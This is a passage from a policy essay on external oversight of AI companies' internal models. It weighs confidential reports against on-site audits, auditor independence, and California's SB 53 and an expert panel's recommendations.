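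All four projects concern how models behave and how OpenAI oversees them. They could succeed completely without showing how much more capable OpenAI's best internal model is than its best public one.

### Whether confidential checks are enough

The case for secrecy depends on what a developer would reveal. A description of its security could help a thief, details of its training methods could help a rival, and a list of ways around its safeguards could help a criminal. A benchmark score, or the date when a model first worked, reveals much less, although it might alert a thief to a model worth stealing. Anthropic has published scores for several unreleased models, so it apparently considers the risk acceptable. Charnock and colleagues mention a different risk of disclosure. If one company revealed that it was moving a lot of computing to internal AI research, its rivals might rush to do the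 same.

Kwon and Casper argue that the public has an interest in a company's internal models even if every released model is safe, because internal models shape what the company will release next. They point out that American nuclear regulators have inspectors on site and that drug companies submit trial plans to their regulator before testing begins, so regulators in both industries see sensitive information long before the public could learn of a problem.

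Confidential reports keep information from rivals, but a detailed report could be stolen. SB 53 reduces this risk by requiring only summaries, which also give the state little to check. An audit on the company's premises avoids much of this trade-off because evaluators can examine the evidence without taking it away. Such audits are more promising than confidential reports, provided that the auditors are independent and can publish a useful conclusion.

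The auditors could bound the release gap with a one-sentence conclusion, for example that no model in use at the company on a given date scored more than five points above its best public model on a named index. This would not reveal how the company built its models. The auditors would need to know that they had seen every model, and the bound would apply only to measured scores, since any of the models might do better with better elicitation.

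Auditor independence may be harder to achieve. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Anthropic has proposed that companies pay into a state-managed fund instead of paying their evaluators directly. It also wants developers to publish risk reports at least every six months, covering any internal models that are substantially more capable than public ones, according to *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026). That wording might not cover a model that is only "somewhat more capable". OpenAI proposed annual audits of whether companies follow their own rules and the law, with separate technical reviews when serious risks arise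 during training, testing or internal use.

On 18 November an expert panel convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. The panel also wants developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, report critical incidents within 48 hours, and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) says independent testing would cover training and development as well as release. These are only recommendations. From 7 December, legislators can introduce bills to enact them.
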